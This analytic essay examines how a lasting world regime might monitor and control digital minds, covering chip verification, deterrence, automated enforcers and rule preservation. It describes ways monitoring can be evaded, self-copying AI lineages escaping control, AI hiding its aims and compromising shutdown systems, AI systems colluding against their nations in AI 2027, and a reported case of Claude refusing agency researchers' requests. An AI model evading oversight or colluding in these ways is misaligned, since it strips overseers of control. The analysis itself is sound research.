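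PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* argues that AI disrupts autocracies as well as helping them keep control. The political effects, according to the paper, depend on the strength of civil society, the capacity of existing institutions and how a government adopts the technology. A world authority could differ from today's autocracies in all three respects. Their experience suggests that AI can make unrest easier to contain, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often such an authority would fail.

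### Why computers are easier to watch

A digital mind needs chips, and the chips need electricity and cooling. Ten thousand current AI chips draw more than ten megawatts, nearly all of which leaves the building as heat. Only a few factories can make the most advanced chips. A chip can also record what it has been doing, which gives inspectors evidence they cannot get from a human brain.

Researchers have developed these ideas mainly for verification, which means checking that each party to an agreement is doing what it promised, in agreements between states to limit dangerous AI development. The methods could also apply to rules about digital minds. If inspectors can establish which models a data center ran and how many copies of each, they can check whether it obeyed a limit on copying.

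In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed an early scheme of this kind in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*. Software built into the chips would occasionally record the chips' stored weights, the numbers that make up a neural network. Developers would keep enough information about each training run to prove how it had produced those weights. Governments would also track the supply of chips, so that nobody could secretly gather a large number outside the system.

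Random sampling makes such a scheme practical. If a forbidden project uses a fraction f of all chips, and inspectors check the records of n chips chosen at random, then

P(detection) = 1 − (1 − f)^n

A project that uses 1 percent of the chips has a 95 percent chance of appearing in a sample of about 300 chips. The sample does not need to grow with the total number of chips, so inspectors would check about as many in a world with ten million chips as in one with a hundred thousand. But a project that uses only 0.01 percent would require a sample of about 30,000 for the same chance of detection. These figures hold only if nobody can falsify the records and every chip is on the list.

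A registry of chips would supply that list. It would record each chip when it left the factory and at every sale, and inspectors would compare the entries with what they found in data centers. Even a small proportion of missing chips could matter. A registry that accounted for 99 percent of ten million chips would lose track of 100,000. At eight chips per mind, the estimate used above for a human-level watcher, those could run 12,500 digital minds.

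### Methods for checking what computers are doing

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, gives the fullest account of how monitoring methods might be combined. Under its approach, inspectors must check both that the work a country declares is what it says it is and follows the rules, and that there is no undeclared work in known or hidden data centers. The paper proposes six largely independent ways of doing this, three that rely on technology and three that rely on people.

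The first approach relies on security features inside the chips. A chip can block unapproved software, keep its data private even from the machine's owner, and produce a trustworthy record of the programs it has run. This offers the closest view of what a chip is doing. But a country would have to trust chips that a rival may have designed or built with a hidden weakness. One research problem is therefore how to scan a finished chip and confirm that its circuits match the published design. Countries might also have to replace existing chips that are not secure enough.

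Network taps are separate devices that intercept data passing between chips so inspectors can check whether it matches the declared work. Both sides would examine the taps' design before agreeing to use them. Some versions would work with existing chips, but the strongest would need new hardware around those chips.

A third technical method uses power meters and other sensors to estimate how much computing a data center has done. Inspectors then rerun randomly chosen parts of the declared work on a small set of computers that both sides trust. If the declared work is genuine but does not account for all the computing, the data center must also have done undeclared work.

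The weak point of this method is that inspectors have to know how efficiently the declared work could have run. Suppose a data center could use 40 percent of its chips' theoretical capacity but claims to have managed only 35 percent. An eighth of its useful capacity would then be free for secret work. In a center with 100,000 chips, that equals the output of 12,500. Rerunning the work is also difficult to rely on, because the same model given the same input may produce different outputs on different machines, and inspectors must be able to tell this harmless variation from cheating.

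The other three methods are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and intelligence gathering by states. They need little new technology, and their effectiveness depends mostly on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. If each person on a secret project had an independent 0.5 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, a project with 500 people would have about an 8 percent chance of staying secret for the year, compared with about 90 percent for a project with 20 people.

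A world with AGI would probably have more projects with few human staff, since digital workers could do most of the work. Whistleblowing may therefore help most in the years before a permanent regime is possible, and become much less useful afterwards unless digital workers also report violations.

Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and public information as weaker evidence that can support the other methods. Satellites can find large buildings, power lines and cooling equipment, but they cannot show what software is running inside. Refusal to cooperate is also evidence, and countries could agree to treat it as a violation, much as nuclear inspectors may presume that a state obstructing them has something to hide.

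The benefit of using several methods depends on whether they fail independently. If each of the six had a 30 percent chance of missing a violation, and their errors were unrelated, all six would miss it only about 0.07 percent of the time. If only the three that rely on people were working, all three would miss it 2.7 percent of the time, and more often if a small, loyal staff defeated them all at once.

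### What exists in 2026

By October 2026, no group of states had agreed to verify limits on AI with this full set of methods. The table shows the status of each method, based mainly on Baker and colleagues' July 2025 assessment.

| Method | What it could reveal | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Chips missing from declared sites | Sellers and export authorities hold partial records; there is no global registry |
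| Records made by chips | Which models and programs ran | Basic security features are common; versions that rival states could trust are still research |
| Network taps | Traffic that does not fit the declared work | Research; suitable devices and methods of analysis are not ready |
| Power sensors and rerun samples | Undeclared work in a known data center | Power meters exist; the full method is still research |
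| Whistleblower programs and interviews | Violations that staff know about | Ready to use, but of uncertain effectiveness |
| Intelligence and satellite images | Hidden projects and large data centers | States already use both for other purposes |

The methods that are ready are therefore the ones that rely most on people failing to keep secrets. Baker and colleagues say a determined state could probably get around the technical methods until research advances substantially. They found a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified, but many of the devices don't exist yet, and nobody has tested them against a serious opponent.

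Rival states would also want to protect their models, data and military secrets from the inspectors. Baker and colleagues propose analyzing sensitive records on computers that both sides have secured and that release only the verdict. Digital inspectors might help, because their hosts could reset them after each visit so that they took away only a statement of whether the site had followed the rules. Both sides would still have to trust the inspectors' design. A world government could demand entry, but nobody outside it could check how it used what it learned.

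Another problem is choosing rules that achieve their purpose. Inspectors might prove that a model's training used less than an agreed amount of computing without showing that the model was safe. Similarly, a regime might count digital minds accurately without knowing which were conscious, or which were likely to copy themselves without limit if they could.

Perhaps the most serious difficulty for a permanent regime is that these methods could catch only large projects. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. This limit suits an agreement about training the largest models, and it spares ordinary users from inspection. But at eight chips per mind, a threshold of 2,000 chips would leave room for 250 human-level minds. A lineage that began as a single mind could double almost eight times before reaching it.

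In the earlier example, the regime had a 20 percent chance of stopping an escaped lineage at each of twenty doublings, and 1.2 percent of lineages survived. If the regime couldn't detect a lineage during the first eight doublings, about 7 percent would survive. The regime could lower the threshold, but it would then have to inspect many more computers and intrude on many more people. If software improves so that a mind needs fewer chips, the regime would have to keep lowering the threshold to detect lineages as early as before.

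## Enforcement by machines, at home and between states

Monitoring changes behavior only if someone punishes violations or physically stops them, and a regime needs the means to do both. If inspectors find that a company is running more digital minds than its license allows and nothing happens, the company learns that it can continue.

### When punishment is enough

The standard condition for deterrence is that a person or company who weighs costs against benefits will obey a rule if

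p × F > G

where G is the gain from breaking the rule, F is the penalty, and p is the chance that the authority catches the offender and imposes it.

If the company earns an extra $10 million from its unlicensed minds and the chance of being caught, p, is 20 percent, the fine has to exceed $50 million to deter it. If p is 50 percent, the fine only has to exceed $20 million. Better monitoring can therefore make up for lighter penalties, but even perfect monitoring deters nobody if there is no penalty. Fines are also limited by what the offender can pay. A company worth $30 million that faces a 20 percent risk stands to lose at most $6 million on average, which is less than the $10 million it gains, so it would break the rule however large the official fine.

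The chance p also depends on the authority's willingness to act. If inspectors catch 80 percent of violations and prosecutors pursue a quarter of those, p is 20 percent.

Many rules need nothing more than this. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom gives the example of emissions that warm the planet. The harm builds up slowly, so a government can punish polluters afterwards, and it doesn't matter much if a few escape. The temptation may also be small. Bostrom guesses that a saving of perhaps less than 1 percent of income would lead half the world's population to do something this harmful. If polluters had a 20 percent chance of being punished, a fine of just over 5 percent of income would outweigh a 1 percent saving. A tax on digital minds that outsource their mental functions could probably work the same way, since a few tax evaders would do little damage in a year.

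### Offenders whom punishment does not deter

The condition fails for the people Bostrom describes who plot to destroy cities. No punishment would deter them, so F is effectively zero. Bostrom argues that persuading or treating such people would not help much either, and that halving their number might reduce the risk from a newly discovered weapon by only 5 or 10 percent.

He reasons that nobody knows how destructive the weapon would be. One user might be able to kill a million people, or everyone alive, and he treats each tenfold step in between as about equally likely. The number of attackers needed to devastate civilization is therefore also uncertain across about four tenfold steps. Halving the number of willing attackers helps only if the number needed lies between the old total and the new one. On a logarithmic scale, a factor of two covers about 30 percent of one tenfold step, so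 the chance that halving helps is roughly 8 percent.

The remaining option is interception. According to Bostrom, its chances of success depend on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparation is, and whether it looks different from permitted activity.

A digital mind that copies itself may be just as hard to deter, for another reason. If it cares more about its goals or its lineage than about any particular copy, deleting one copy out of a thousand is a small penalty, and the penalty shrinks as the number of copies grows. This is an inference from the nature of copying, but MacAskill and Moorhouse make a related point about stopping such minds in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). By the time people discover that an AI system has been hiding its aims, it could have made many copies of itself and compromised the systems meant to shut it down.

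Copying also changes the odds of eliminating a lineage. In the earlier example, the regime had a 20 percent chance of destroying an entire escaped lineage at each doubling, and 1.2 percent of lineages survived twenty doublings. Suppose instead that each success destroys only one copy. A lineage that starts with a single mind either loses it at once (20 percent) or has two copies, each of which faces the same odds. If x is the chance that the lineage eventually dies out, then

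x = 0.2 + 0.8x²

The solution is x = 25 percent, so three in four lineages survive. To ensure that every lineage dies out, the regime would have to destroy at least half of all copies at each doubling.

Copies think alike, so the regime's investigators could study a captured one to work out where the others are hiding, and one capture might lead to all of them. Some digital minds might also fear deletion as much as people fear death, which could deter them from copying themselves. Selection would work against that fear, however, because the minds that copied themselves anyway would leave more descendants.

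Stopping such a lineage means cutting off its electricity, seizing its chips, or using chips designed not to run it. If it doubles every month, a regime that needs six weeks to obtain a court order will always be behind. Bostrom makes a similar point about weapons. Warning might come only hours or days ahead, so the means of interception would have to exist already. He suggests that a government could build them early and leave them mostly unused, though he accepts that even an idle system would make oppression more likely.

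### The guardianship dilemma

Until now, governments have needed people to apply force for them, and those people can refuse orders or turn on the government. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) describes how an army strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove him, while weakening it may leave him unprotected. Coups caused more than two thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002. A few countries, such as Costa Rica, avoid the problem by having no army, but most rulers can't take that risk.

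McMahon and Slantchev argue that the usual account of the dilemma leaves something out. A general who seizes power also inherits the ruler's enemies. In their model, the ruler gives a general an army of strength m. The ruler's own defenses have a strength of 1, and the outside threat, which may be foreign or domestic, has a strength of T. If the general is as competent as the ruler, his chance of winning a fight equals his share of the combined strength of the two sides. Ruling is worth 1 to him, his place in the existing order is worth b, and attempting a coup costs him c. He loses everything if the outside threat wins. It follows that he rebels when

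m/(m + T) × [m/(m + 1) − b] > c

Suppose, using invented numbers, that m is 3, b is 0.5 and c is 0.1. The general would then have a 75 percent chance of overthrowing the ruler. If the outside threat has a strength of 1, the left side is about 0.19 and he rebels. If it has a strength of 6, the left side falls to about 0.08 and he stays loyal, because he would probably lose his prize to the enemy soon after winning it.

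A serious threat that everyone recognizes therefore makes an army more loyal. The ruler is in danger when he misjudges the threat. If he expects a threat of 6, he may build an army of 3, and a general with better intelligence who knows the threat is only 1 will use that army against him.

McMahon and Slantchev do not discuss world governments, but their model suggests that one with a human army would find it harder to keep its generals loyal, because it would have no foreign enemies. With T at zero, the general in the example rebels unless the government halves his army to 1.5 or raises the value of his position from 0.5 to 0.65. The smaller army would be enough for a government that expected no trouble, but not for one that had to be ready for a rare, very large attack. In most years, that second government's army would be far stronger than the threat it faced.

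Soldiers can also bring down a ruler by declining to put down an uprising, as Paine (2022) points out in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*. Competent armies often survive a change of regime intact, so they have little reason to save the old ruler. In his account, a competent army stays loyal only when the rebels are radical enough to threaten the whole elite, including the officers.

### What automated forces change

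The loyal AI enforcers proposed in *AGI and Lock-in* would avoid this problem. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, they would be like a general who places no value on ruling, and who therefore never rebels, however strong his army or weak the outside threat. Paine's worry wouldn't apply either, because AI enforcers would have no careers to protect under the next government.

MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that automation would free a dictator from needing supporters who might abandon him, but they also think it could make coups more likely. A cyberattack can disable a conventional army, but it could give the attacker control of an automated one. An insider could secretly add instructions, or the builders could leave a hidden loyalty in the system. If industry were growing explosively, a leading AI company might build an army of its own.

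So the dilemma would remain, with different people as the guardians. A ruler with an automated army has to worry about the people who design, update and command it, a much smaller group than the soldiers of a conventional army. A smaller group is easier to watch, but its members would also find it easier to conspire, and they would not have to persuade any soldiers to follow them. Ordinary people would also lose a form of protection, because there would be no soldiers who could refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

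### A supplier refuses

A company that supplies AI to a government can refuse some uses of it, much as a soldier can refuse an order. In 2026 the American AI company Anthropic did this in a dispute with the US Defense Department.

According to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, Anthropic and three other American companies signed contracts with the department in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million. In later negotiations, Anthropic asked for two exceptions to the lawful use of its Claude models. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) lists these as mass surveillance of Americans at home and fully autonomous weapons. The company argued that such surveillance violates fundamental rights and that current models are not reliable enough for such weapons. It also said that operational decisions belong to the military and that its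 exceptions concerned only these broad kinds of use.

On February 27, 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that he was having the company designated a risk to the military's supply chain. By May 1, the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other companies on its classified systems.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. In August a federal judge in California ruled for the company under one of those laws, calling the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

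In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains the reasoning. The government presented evidence that Claude had refused requests from researchers at one agency, and it noted that Anthropic considered a possible operation a breach of its terms of use. The court found it reasonable for the department to fear that people might die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. The law did not require the company to have intended harm.

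The vote was two to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the court also gave weight to the fact that Anthropic had trained the model and could, in theory, send it updates. The government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the military version after deployment, and Anthropic had since resolved the refusals. Varona's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the court in October to reconsider. Its challenge was still open in mid-November.

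The Pentagon still had access to AI after one supplier refused, because other suppliers were available. A refusal would matter more if only one company could build the system, or if every company able to build it set the same limits.

The appeals court's reasoning also applies to a permanent regime. If a supplier can change or withhold a system, whoever uses that system for enforcement depends on the supplier's goodwill. A regime that wanted to last would have good reason to own its models outright, which would remove another group of people able to refuse. Still, the case is better evidence of how governments treat reluctant suppliers than of how automated forces behave, because it was a dispute about contract terms in a country with independent courts, and nobody claimed that a machine had disobeyed during a battle.

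### Why rivals cannot simply promise

Perfectly obedient machines would give a government control over only its own territory. Bostrom notes that strong control at home may even have made wars between states worse. The bloodiest wars depended on modern governments' ability to tax, conscript and persuade their own people.

A global agreement needs some other way to hold states to their word. Assadi draws on the political scientist James Fearon, who asked in 1995 why rational states ever fight. War destroys things that both sides want, so both should usually prefer some peaceful bargain. Fearon's explanations for why states still fight include private information and the commitment problem.

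States have private information about their own strength and resolve that they cannot always reveal safely. The United States might struggle to prove that its nuclear forces would survive a first strike without showing an enemy how to destroy them. Assadi suggests that cryptography could help, for example through zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. But technology might equally make deception easier, and he thinks it would be a mistake to be very confident either way.

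The commitment problem would remain even if both sides knew everything. Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100, the stronger has a 60 percent chance of winning a war, and fighting would do 10 worth of damage to each side. The stronger country can expect 50 from a war and the weaker one 30. A peaceful split of 60 to 40 is better for both.

But the extra territory makes the stronger country stronger. If its chance of winning rises to 80 percent, it can expect 70 from a war, so it will demand at least 70 to keep the peace. That would leave the weaker country with at most 30 and perhaps as little as 10. The weaker country can foresee this, and it can expect 30 from fighting now, so it has no reason to sign. Both countries would like the stronger one to be able to bind itself, but no court or police force could hold it to its promise.

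### An enforcer that both sides build

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that AI could solve this problem. Rivals who disagree about values but can accept a compromise might jointly design AI systems whose goal is that compromise, and give them the means, including weapons, to enforce it. They call the idea speculative, and regard getting rivals to agree as a much bigger obstacle to lasting institutions than the cost.

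In the example, such an enforcer would only have to reduce what the stronger country could expect from a war from 70 to less than 60, without defeating it outright. Keeping the bargain would then be the better choice. This is the deterrence condition again, and it holds only if both countries are sure the enforcer will act.

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe two versions. In one, each country keeps its own automated army but restricts it, in a way the other can verify, so that it cannot break the treaty. In the other, a separate "treaty bot" enforces the treaty on both countries. Under the first, neither country has to hand over its weapons, but each keeps physical control of its machines and has years to look for a way around the restriction. The treaty bot is harder for either country to tamper with, but both would be powerless against it.

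The proposal assumes that enemies can work together on an engineering project without one of them sabotaging it. Assadi doubts that this is a safe assumption and cites the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers write harmful code that looks innocent to expert judges. In 2015, entrants wrote code for an imagined disarmament treaty, under which a device would compare an object with a known warhead and report only yes or no, to protect military secrets. The winning program covertly changed how much of the data it compared, so a country could present an object containing very little fissile material, get credit for dismantling a weapon, and keep the real one. A stricter programming language might have prevented this trick, but the two sides could still misunderstand what their shared code would do.

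That was an ordinary program, which experts could read line by line. Some writers expect advanced AI systems to prove their good faith by sharing their code. But Assadi points out that if such systems resemble today's neural networks, their code may be no more readable to them than our brains are to us.

Countries might ask their own AI systems to check the design, but those systems might not be loyal. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, American and Chinese AI systems design a joint successor called Consensus-1, which is supposed to keep the peace. The two systems have goals of their own, and Consensus-1 is a compromise between those goals rather than between the interests of the two countries.

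### One treaty, from drafting to breach

Suppose two equally strong countries, A and B, want a treaty that limits how many digital minds each may run and bans them from attacking each other. They decide to build a separate enforcer.

The two countries begin by exchanging facts that both would rather keep secret, such as how many chips and weapons they have. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI delegates could negotiate with full knowledge of these facts, report only the agreed text, and forget the rest. Each country must be able to verify that the other's figures are true and that the delegates do forget.

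The figures matter because they determine how strong the enforcer has to be. Suppose each country starts with forces of strength 1 and gives 90 percent of them to the enforcer, so that the enforcer has a strength of 1.8 and each country has 0.1. By the formula in McMahon and Slantchev's model, the enforcer would have about a 95 percent chance of defeating either country. If each gave up only half its forces, the chance would be 67 percent. And if B had secretly kept a reserve of 0.5, the enforcer's chance of beating B would fall from 95 to 75 percent. So each country must verify the other's remaining forces as well as those it hands over.

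That could be very difficult with new kinds of weapons. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that one large aircraft hangar could hold enough insect-sized killer drones to target every person on Earth. (They appear to have halved each drone's volume by mistake, but two hangars would be enough.) Bostrom suggests that a global institution might keep its own nuclear weapons as insurance against a state that rearms in secret.

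An enforcer this strong would also have a 90 percent chance of defeating both countries together. So the guardianship dilemma arises again between states, and the two countries have something close to a world government. Assadi likewise holds that global institutions would become a world government once they could enforce their decisions directly.

Next, the countries build the enforcer. They must each verify that the finished system has the goals in the treaty, that it has no hidden trigger, and that the copies in service are identical to the one they inspected. They must repeat these checks after every update, because an update could invalidate all the earlier results.

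Once the treaty is in force, the enforcer inspects data centers, using methods such as chip records and power measurements. A and B must each be able to verify that the list of the other's sites is complete, that the sensors report what is really happening there, and that the inspections do not reveal its own secrets to the other.

Suppose B appears from sensor readings to be running twice as many minds as the treaty allows. The enforcer has to decide quickly whether this is a faulty reading, a minor excess or an attempt to break out of the treaty. If B's hidden minds began at 1 percent of the legal number and doubled every month, they would equal the legal number in less than seven months, so a tribunal that took a year to decide would be too late.

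Taking a deposit from a country that breaks the rules could be a milder first response. Assadi describes a proposal by Jon Hovi and colleagues that countries joining an environmental treaty deposit large sums in escrow. A third party would hold the money and keep it from any country that broke the rules, so the penalty would not depend on the offender's willingness to pay. Cryptographic escrow services that need no trusted bank already exist, though their main users are criminals. But a deposit deters only if the chance of losing it, multiplied by its size, exceeds the gain from breaking the rules, and no deposit would deter a country that expected to gain control of the world.

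If B carried on, the enforcer would shut down the surplus chips, by force if necessary. A must be confident that the enforcer will act even if B threatens retaliation. B must be confident that the enforcer will act only on genuine evidence and stop once B complies. Without that assurance, B might reasonably treat any intervention as the start of a war and strike first.

A permanent regime would last long enough for even rare false alarms to be dangerous. If the enforcer made one decision a day and wrongly decided to attack only once in a million decisions, it would attack by mistake about once every 2,700 years, or about 365 times in a million years. Requiring human approval before any use of force would prevent some of these mistakes, but it would also give the offending country more time and someone to bribe or threaten.

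MacAskill and Moorhouse add that such agreements could continue indefinitely even if both parties came to regret them. A and B would have to accept this risk to solve the commitment problem, because an enforcer that either country could call off would not bind that country.

### Talks and promises in 2026

States have built nothing like this enforcer. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes civilian nuclear power and checks that countries do not use it to make weapons, can withhold help from a state it believes is seeking a bomb. Assadi uses the agency to show that global institutions rely on weak rewards and penalties, because they cannot use force against a state that defies them.

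For AI, even weak penalties are mostly missing. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on superintelligence, according to *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, September 2026). The next exchange was due by November. Talks like these can reduce the problem of private information, because each government learns more about what the other fears and what it has seen go wrong. They don't reduce the commitment problem, because either government can stop talking at any time.

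A few days later Trump and the heads of six American technology companies signed an accord on superintelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026) reports that each company promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and binds no other country. Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace of development, and that countries cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that commitment.

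In the deterrence condition, outside auditors and evaluators could raise only p, the chance that somebody notices a violation. The penalty, F, is close to zero because the accord itself sets none, though a company that broke its promise might suffer in reputation and Congress might respond with a law.

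## Making the rules impossible to alter

An enforcer that neither country can call off protects both only while it enforces the rules they agreed to. The rules it enforces can change without anyone repealing them. Faults may corrupt the stored text or the mind that holds it. Interpreters may come to read an intact text differently. The AI systems acting on their rulings may also begin to pursue something else, even if the interpreters stay faithful to the text.

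Engineers can put numbers on corrupted storage. Interpretation and the conduct of the agents are much harder to pin down.

### Storing the rules without errors

Computers store data as bits, each a 0 or a 1, and radiation or a failing part occasionally flips one. The simplest protection is to keep several copies and go with the majority. If each copy has an independent chance p of being wrong, then

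P(majority of three is wrong) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

At a 1 percent error rate, the majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03 percent of the time. With five copies, at least three must be wrong, which happens about 0.001 percent of the time. Each further pair of copies divides the error rate by about thirty. More efficient codes need much less extra space. For long messages, they can make the chance of error as small as anyone likes while lengthening the message by only a fixed factor.

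*AGI and Lock-in* links to a rough estimate of what it would take to keep a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of data intact for a billion years. The estimate uses an error rate for ordinary computer memory, in which each bit has about a 1.5 in 100 billion chance of flipping each day. It assumes that the computer stores multiple copies of each bit and resets them all to the majority value once a day.

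| Copies of each bit | After a billion years |
|---|---|
| 1 | A given bit has a 0.4% chance of never having flipped |
| 3 | About two million bits of the petabyte are wrong |
| 5 | The whole petabyte has a 99.99% chance of being intact |

Voting among copies of a bit inside one machine does not protect against an earthquake or a careless deletion, so the institution would also keep backups in distant places and replace any it lost. Suppose there are five sites, each with a 0.1 percent chance of losing its data on any day, and a lost copy takes a day to replace. The chance that all five fail on the same day at some point in a billion years is about 0.04 percent. Keeping five copies of each bit at each of the five sites would take 25 petabytes of storage for every petabyte of data. That would be expensive for everything a civilization records, but if the rules and the minds that interpret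 them made up a thousandth of its data, total storage would grow by only 2.4 percent.

These figures assume that errors are independent, but a meteor that hits a computer destroys every copy inside it. If a war or faulty update wiped out all five sites together once in 100 million years on average, the chance of lasting a billion years would be about 0.005 percent, however rarely the sites failed individually. Backups also don't protect against design flaws, because every copy shares them. The estimate also assumes that a working civilization supplies electricity and new hardware.

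A mind has to be run as well as stored, and errors can build up over a long calculation. In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann showed how to prevent this. The computer breaks the work into steps, performs each step on several pieces of hardware, and passes on the most common result. The error rate falls exponentially as hardware is added, so the number of copies has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Reliable computation of w steps therefore takes on the order of w log w operations. A calculation of a trillion steps needs only about twice as much hardware per step as one of a million.

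All of this works because digital values are discrete. A bit that should be 1 can be pushed back to 1, but a continuous quantity that has moved slightly can't be corrected this way, because any nearby value could have been the original. Almost all AI systems today run on discrete numbers, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman see no sign that this will change soon.

### What exact copying does to selection

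Error correction also removes almost all of the random mutation that selection could act on. With five copies of every bit, a trillion digital minds of one petabyte each would collect about 100 million errors in total over a billion years. With seven copies, which take 40 percent more storage, the expected total falls to about 0.005. A regime could get much the same result with fewer resources by comparing each mind with its original before allowing it to copy itself.

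Minds that begin as exact copies still have different experiences. One that manages a mine may learn to acquire equipment before anyone else does because it gets more done that way, while a copy working in a school may not. If the mining copy then duplicates itself, including its memories, the new copies inherit the habit, and error correction preserves it as exactly as it would have preserved the original character. Error correction therefore does not stop this Lamarckian evolution, or agent-directed evolution, in which minds deliberately redesign themselves.

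A regime could block both by allowing only approved originals to be copied. New copies would then not inherit what earlier minds had learned, so selection could not accumulate changes. But every new worker would have to learn its job from the beginning, and the minds with the most to gain from breaking the rule would also be the best at getting what they want. Selection could also return if officials kept licensing more copies of whichever approved design was the most productive.

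### Asking the original judge

Even a perfectly preserved text leaves questions open. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give the example of the Bible, which has too little detail for anyone to work out what its authors would have thought of moral dilemmas raised by new technology. They suggest storing an institution's goal as a mind instead, such as an emulation of one of the founders or an AI system that has discussed at length with the founders how their principles apply to difficult cases. When an unclear case came up, the institution would restart the mind from its stored state and ask it.

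The philosopher William MacAskill makes this a central part of Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). In his version, a dominant power trains an AGI to understand a constitution and to have the goal of enforcing it. The power gives the AGI control over military and police machines, stores copies of it in several places, and reloads the original to check its successors as they learn. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to settle disputes about the US Constitution, instead of having a Supreme Court interpret their words.

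A freshly started judge has had no time to drift, but it must learn the facts of the case, and learning them might change its values. Someone then has to determine whether the judge has been corrupted or has responded sensibly to what it learned. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest several warning signs of corruption. The informed judge may favor something that the original values plainly rule out. An uninformed copy, given a faithful summary of the judge's reasoning, may be confident that the reasoning breaks a rule that, by the copy's own values, should never be broken. Or the verdict may depend on something irrelevant, such as the order in which the judge heard the arguments.

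Each of these suggests a test. Less-informed copies can question the informed judge at length, and other AI systems can search for accurate summaries that would lead those copies to object. For important decisions, the institution can start many copies of the original judge, brief each one differently, and let them compare conclusions and advise on how to brief one another.

### An old weapons ban and a new technology

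Suppose the founders of a regime ban biological weapons, which they define as microbes or toxins meant to cause disease or death in humans, animals or plants. Three thousand years later, a laboratory writes a program that spreads from one digital mind to another and destroys their memories. The program is not a microbe or a toxin, and its victims are not humans, animals or plants. Yet it does to digital minds roughly what the founders wanted to stop anyone from doing to people. The case is harder still because a milder version of the program also spreads by itself, but repairs security flaws.

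The regime starts 100 copies of the original judge. Each has to learn what a digital mind is, whether one can be harmed, and what the program does. Half hear about the destroyed memories first, and the other half hear about the repairs first.

If 97 of the 100 copies would ban the program, and the order of the briefings made no difference, the founders' values settle the case fairly clearly. But suppose 45 of the 50 who heard about the destruction first want a ban, compared with 15 of the 50 who heard about the repairs first. The ban wins 60 to 40. If 80 of the copies had heard about the repairs first, it would have lost by about 42 to 58. A majority vote evens out random differences between judges, but here the result depends mostly on how the regime arranged the briefings.

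An uninformed copy might be little help, because it could reasonably conclude that the other judges had gone wrong if it were told only that the ban on biological weapons now covers a piece of software. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that a summary that leaves out crucial facts can make a good decision sound terrible. Their proposal would need either a strict definition of a faithful summary or a very high bar for letting a less-informed copy overrule a better-informed one.

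If the disagreement persists, a cautious institution can choose an option that is imperfect but clearly not catastrophic. For example, it might keep the program on isolated computers, forbid its release, and tell its judges to stop thinking about the question. If one argument keeps causing trouble, the institution can train weak AI systems to recognize it and keep it from reaching the other AI systems. It could also avoid any philosophy or technology that might raise such questions, though how much the regime would lose by this depends on how much it needs to learn.

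The founders might also accept some disagreement over borderline cases. A ban on weapons of mass destruction can work without matching its creators' opinion on every such case, provided it stops all flagrant uses and interferes little with ordinary life.

Returning to the original judge avoids a problem with human courts that reason from their own precedents, which can move a long way in small steps because each ruling becomes the starting point for the next. The stored judge starts from the same place every time, so one mistaken ruling doesn't lead to another. But as the world changes, the judge needs a longer briefing before it can rule. The briefing might take a day after three thousand years, but after a million it might amount to an education, and whoever designed that education would have much of the power that the founders meant to give the judge.

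### Keeping the working agents from drifting

An enforcement agency could not start a fresh judge for every decision it makes. The agents doing the daily work need memories and skills, and each thing they learn could change their aims.

For tasks that need little background, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose frequently resetting the agents to a state that the institution has tested thoroughly. If each of a million agents had a 1 in 10,000 chance of drifting each day, about 306,000 would have drifted after ten years without resets. With weekly resets, the number would never rise much above 700.

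An AI detective a year into a case can't be reset without losing what it has learned. One proposal is to have such work supervised by copies that have seen less. A supervisor may know too little to judge every action, but it could still block anything catastrophic. In research, for example, the institution would find the smallest change to a trusted system that gives it a necessary skill, test the result, and let the modified system think about the problem for as long as it needs. Copies that had spent much less time on the subject would have to approve each new idea or design. If drift is random, the institution could also give the same decision to many agents and follow the majority.

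If each agent interpreted a complicated goal for itself, agents in different places might come to interpret it differently and end up in conflict. To avoid this, a central interpreter would decide what the rules mean, and the other agents would aim to do what that interpreter wants. Supervisors would check whether an agent can predict the interpreter's rulings and whether it intends to follow them. Both are easier to test than whether the agent has exactly the right values, and an agent in doubt can ask the interpreter. Because one interpreter would be a single point of failure, there might be several, which would settle their differences before announcing a ruling.

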